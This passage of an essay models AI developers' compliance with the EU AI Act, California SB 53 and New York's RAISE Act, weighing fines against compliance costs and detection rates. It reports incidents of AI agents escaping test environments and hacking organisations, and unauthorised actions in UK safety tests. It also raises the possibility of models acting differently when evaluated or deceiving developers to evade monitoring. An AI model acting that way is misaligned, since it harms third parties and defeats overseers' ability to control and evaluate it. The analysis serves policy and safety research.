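Polyak and Zdyrski avoid part of this problem by matching one unit of model time to one calendar year when they fit the data. At the 2010 level of friction, their model then takes about 105 years to complete a cycle. The data cover 14 years, about an eighth of a cycle. Nobody has observed a full cycle, so their conclusion that compliance keeps rising and falling comes from the form of the equations.

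Researchers could measure some of the numbers directly instead of fitting them all to behaviour. They can read the fine in a statute, take the inspection cost from an agency's accounts, and estimate the detection rate by sending a second inspector to a random sample of sites, much as experimenters in Gujarat did to check auditors. Field studies can also suggest how quickly firms react. Shimshack and Ward, for example, found that the effect of a fine on paper mills had weakened by the second year. Researchers would then need the data on behaviour to estimate only the few remaining numbers, such as how much the regulator values catching a violation, and could set aside the later years of data to test the result.

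## Putting current AI laws into the model

Three laws now set maximum penalties for developers of the most advanced AI models, so modellers no longer have to invent the fine in the compliance condition, y·d·F > c. The compliance cost and the detection probability are still unknown, but modellers can use the penalties to calculate which values would lead a developer to comply.

### Duties and maximum penalties

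The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, these developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine, given in the European Commission's *Article 101*, also applies to developers that refuse access or supply misleading information.

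California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same duties.

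| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who seeks or imposes fines | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
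| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Neither state law sets up regular inspections. However, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new research centre will evaluate advanced systems and help New York review developers' frameworks. Illinois will require independent audits from 2027. In the basic model, the regulator both finds violations and gains from catching them, but in California and New York, the office that reads the reports can't itself sue a developer for making a false statement or violating its own framework.

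Earlier versions of both states' laws had much larger fines. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's law first allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the change described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have set penalties at up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million.

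### Enforcement so far

*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported that two days before the Commission's powers began, it was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked other organisations. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the rules.

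Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the hacking incidents as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on 6 December that formal probes could open that month.

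*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, but Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from development. If the Act doesn't cover a model that escapes during testing, the fine for letting it escape is zero, however well the AI Office investigates.

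### When the penalties exceed the cost

A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion might save $20 million a year by not complying, which is about what 40 specialists would cost at $500,000 each. The $20 million is an assumption, because the three laws don't specify the cost of complying. A single $1 million fine can't deter this developer even if the regulator catches it every year, because violating would still leave it $19 million a year better off. A fine of 3 percent of revenue is $1.5 billion, so it deters once the yearly chance of being caught exceeds 20/1,500, or about 1.3 percent.

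Compliance costs far more if it forces the developer to delay a major release. The last column of the table assumes that c is $500 million, or 1 percent of revenue.

| What a caught developer loses | Amount | Yearly chance needed if c = $20 million | Yearly chance needed if c = $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One California fine | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| 15 California fines | $15 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
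| 15 New York fines | $43 million | 47% | Cannot deter |
| One California fine and 2% of revenue through lost reputation | $1,001 million | 2% | 50% |
| Maximum EU fine | $1,500 million | 1.3% | 33% |
| Maximum EU fine and three months of EU sales | $4,000 million | 0.5% | 12.5% |

A developer would reach 15 violations by publishing no framework, skipping four quarterly summaries and releasing ten models without a report. The total fine could exceed $20 million only after at least 21 violations in California or eight in New York. Neither law specifies how to count a violation that continues for months. A US Senate bill that Mills describes would settle this with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The fine for one violation lasting a year could then reach $91 million. If c is $20 million, a fine that large would be enough to deter a developer with a 22 percent chance of being caught.

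The last row assumes that a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from the EU. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 provides for a fine if the developer refuses. On these figures, a developer that refused a three-month withdrawal would keep $2.5 billion in sales and risk a fine of $1.5 billion, so the request might not be enough to make it comply unless the Commission could fine it repeatedly. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's offer to reduce a risk legally binding, so the developer can be punished for breaking it, which the White House accord does not provide for.

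Under the state laws, damage to a developer's reputation may matter more than the fine, but both laws keep much of the relevant information private. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only anonymous totals. Customers and employees could therefore punish a developer only if the attorney general sued, the developer disclosed the problem itself, or someone leaked it.

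These thresholds also assume the maximum fine. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. If the Commission fined this developer a tenth of the maximum, deterring a saving of $20 million would require a 13 percent chance of being caught, and even certain detection would not deter a saving of $500 million. Competition also raises c. If complying lowers a developer's chance of winning a $100 billion market by two percentage points, c is $2 billion, more than the maximum EU fine.

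Some developers will comply even where the table shows that a fine can't deter them, as American factories did when penalties were small. The thresholds show the effect of the penalty alone on a developer that cares only about money.

### Following the rules and being safe

The basic model has one compliance cost and one detection probability, but these laws impose duties that differ greatly in both. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, so d is close to 1. If writing one costs $500,000, a $1 million fine deters violations once the chance of enforcement exceeds 50 percent. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the developer followed its framework when a rival was about to release a better model, and following it then might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In the model, developers under California's law would publish the documents and break the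 expensive promises in them.

A developer could also avoid making expensive promises. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, but doesn't set a level of risk that the framework must achieve. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by committing to less. The law also lets developers weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Official figures could therefore show every developer complying while their models became less safe.

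Incident reporting has a similar gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. Separate provisions cover stolen models and models that deceive their developers. If an agent escapes a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone, the incident may fall outside the definition. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm.

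The EU's rules come closer to requiring safety itself, because developers have to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. But developers can show that they comply by relying on an approved code of practice, so the strength of the requirement depends largely on how demanding the code is. The Commission has at least said that it will judge the content of reports, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a spokesperson saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". The same article shows how loose the deadline is. The incident happened in the spring, and the spokesperson would not say when the report arrived.

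### When developers choose how much to invest

Real developers decide how many tests to run and how much time to spend fixing what they find, rather than choosing between one safe option and one unsafe one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) treats safety as a quantity that companies can raise as far as they like. In its model, which is not evolutionary, each company works out its best choice knowing how the other will respond.

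One company builds a general-purpose model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the general-purpose model, the finished product, or both.

In the main example, the product earns 1 for each unit of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each gets 0.5 per unit of safety. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or about 0.188.

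Now suppose that the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 only in the finished product. If the model builder adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.49. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a profit of 0.005. The model builder gets half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost, so it stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

The table gives the results for several minimum levels, using the same equations and an equal split.

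| Minimum safety level | Safety added by the model builder | Safety of the product | Model builder earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the product | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the base model and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

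A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one above 0.5 increases it. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak requirement reduces safety. In a simulation with three specialists, where products also differ in performance, a minimum safety requirement for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum for the base model prevented this.

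The last row shows the opposite effect. Both companies earn more under strict rules than under none, and the product is twice as safe. Each company would like the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, because each does better by cutting back when its turn comes. Strict rules make those promises reliable, which could help explain why some developers ask for regulation, although they might also want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

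A model in which developers only comply or violate can't produce the backfiring result, because no developer in it does more than the rule requires. The result also requires two companies that can shift work onto each other, so a minimum applied to a single company in this model can't make that company less safe. The laws discussed here avoid the arrangement that backfires because they regulate the builders of base models directly. Rules that cover only particular uses of AI carry a greater risk of backfiring.

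The model by Laufer and colleagues assumes that companies always meet the minimum, so it leaves out inspection and fines. It also assumes that customers pay more for safer products. If customers paid nothing for safety, companies would add none without regulation, so a weak rule could not lower safety.

### How much an evaluation can find

The inspection game treats the detection probability as fixed, but for an AI model it depends on how often the dangerous behaviour occurs and how many times the evaluator runs the test. If the behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

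In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions, some of them directed at real people and organisations. According to a Reuters story on Euronext, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. At that rate, an evaluator would have an 8 percent chance of seeing the problem in one run and a 57 percent chance in ten runs. If the behaviour appeared only once in a thousand runs, an evaluator would have an 11 percent chance of seeing it in 122 runs and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance.

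In the earlier example, the EU's fine deters a developer that saves $500 million only if the chance of being caught is at least 33 percent each year. A regulator that had to find the behaviour itself, and carried out one such evaluation of every developer every year, would have only an 11 percent chance of catching it, so the fine would not deter the developer.

The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the evaluator recognises the behaviour and that the AI model acts the same way in tests as in use. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, so legislators evidently took the possibility seriously. The British tests show that an inspection can cause harm, which the regulator may have to account for along with staff and computing.

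Regulators can learn of violations from complaints and whistleblowers as well as from tests. The AI Office has opened channels for both, as Mätzler reports, and California protects employees who report dangers to the authorities. An employee who knows that managers skipped a test can reveal a violation that no evaluation of the finished model would find. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes EU rules, in force since 10 August 2026, for giving independent experts access to models. A developer can be fined for refusing access, so it can't keep d at zero simply by keeping the regulator out.

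### Harms larger than any fine

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Its maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, a thousandth of that property damage threshold. A law could set much larger fines, but a company can't pay more than it owns.

Suppose a developer is worth $200 billion and a disaster would cost the world $2 trillion. Skipping a safety test saves the developer $20 million and raises the chance of the disaster by one in 20,000. The expected harm to the world is $100 million, five times the cost of the test. But even if the disaster destroyed the developer, its expected loss would be only $10 million, so it would do better to skip the test.

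A penalty for skipping the test doesn't have this limit, because the regulator can impose it before anything goes wrong. A $1.5 billion fine would make the test worthwhile for the developer if the chance of being caught exceeded 1.3 percent, whether the possible harm was $2 billion or $2 trillion. This is the best argument for laws that penalise missing precautions, as long as the precautions reduce the risk. When the possible harm is large enough, a regulator also has reason to block a release until it has seen the test results, because blocking it doesn't depend on the developer fearing a fine.

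Large harms also make average compliance, which the models calculate, a less useful measure of success, because one unsafe developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of five developers complies 75 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five comply together only 24 percent of the time. Even if each complies 95 percent of the time, all five comply together only 77 percent of the time.

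### What the new reports could measure

California wrote its law partly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish a similar summary of reports from employees. New York's yearly reports start in 2028.

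Incident totals alone would be hard to interpret, because better reporting raises them just as worse safety does. But California also accepts reports from the public, so the state could estimate how much developers leave out. Suppose outsiders report ten genuine incidents, six of which developers had already reported. Developers are then reporting roughly 60 percent of incidents, and if they reported 12 in total, the true number is about 20. The 60 percent figure would probably be too high, because outsiders tend to notice the incidents that are hardest to hide. The state could publish the percentage without naming any company.

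Researchers could use framework changes to test whether developers copy each other. California and New York require developers to publish every important change and the reason for it, so researchers can compare dates. If one company weakens a commitment and others make the same change within a few months, that would support the copying models, especially if no new technical finding explained the change. Researchers could also use the reports on each new model to check whether developers use fewer outside evaluators just after a rival's release.

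New York charges large developers for the full cost of running its new office, so their bills may provide a figure for inspection cost per developer, although the law doesn't require the state to publish them. The EU's record of information requests, evaluations and fines could help researchers estimate the inspection share and the fines developers actually pay. So far, the EU has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after publicised incidents, which looks more like regulators reacting to accidents than like regulators in the basic model, who respond to how often inspections are worthwhile.

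Much of the most useful information will stay confidential, including individual incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Researchers also can't compare the states as separate experiments, because the same few companies must follow all of these laws. They could still test a model by publishing its predictions before each yearly report comes out. For example, a model fitted to the reports for 2026 and 2027 could predict how many incidents developers will report in 2028 and how many frameworks they will weaken.
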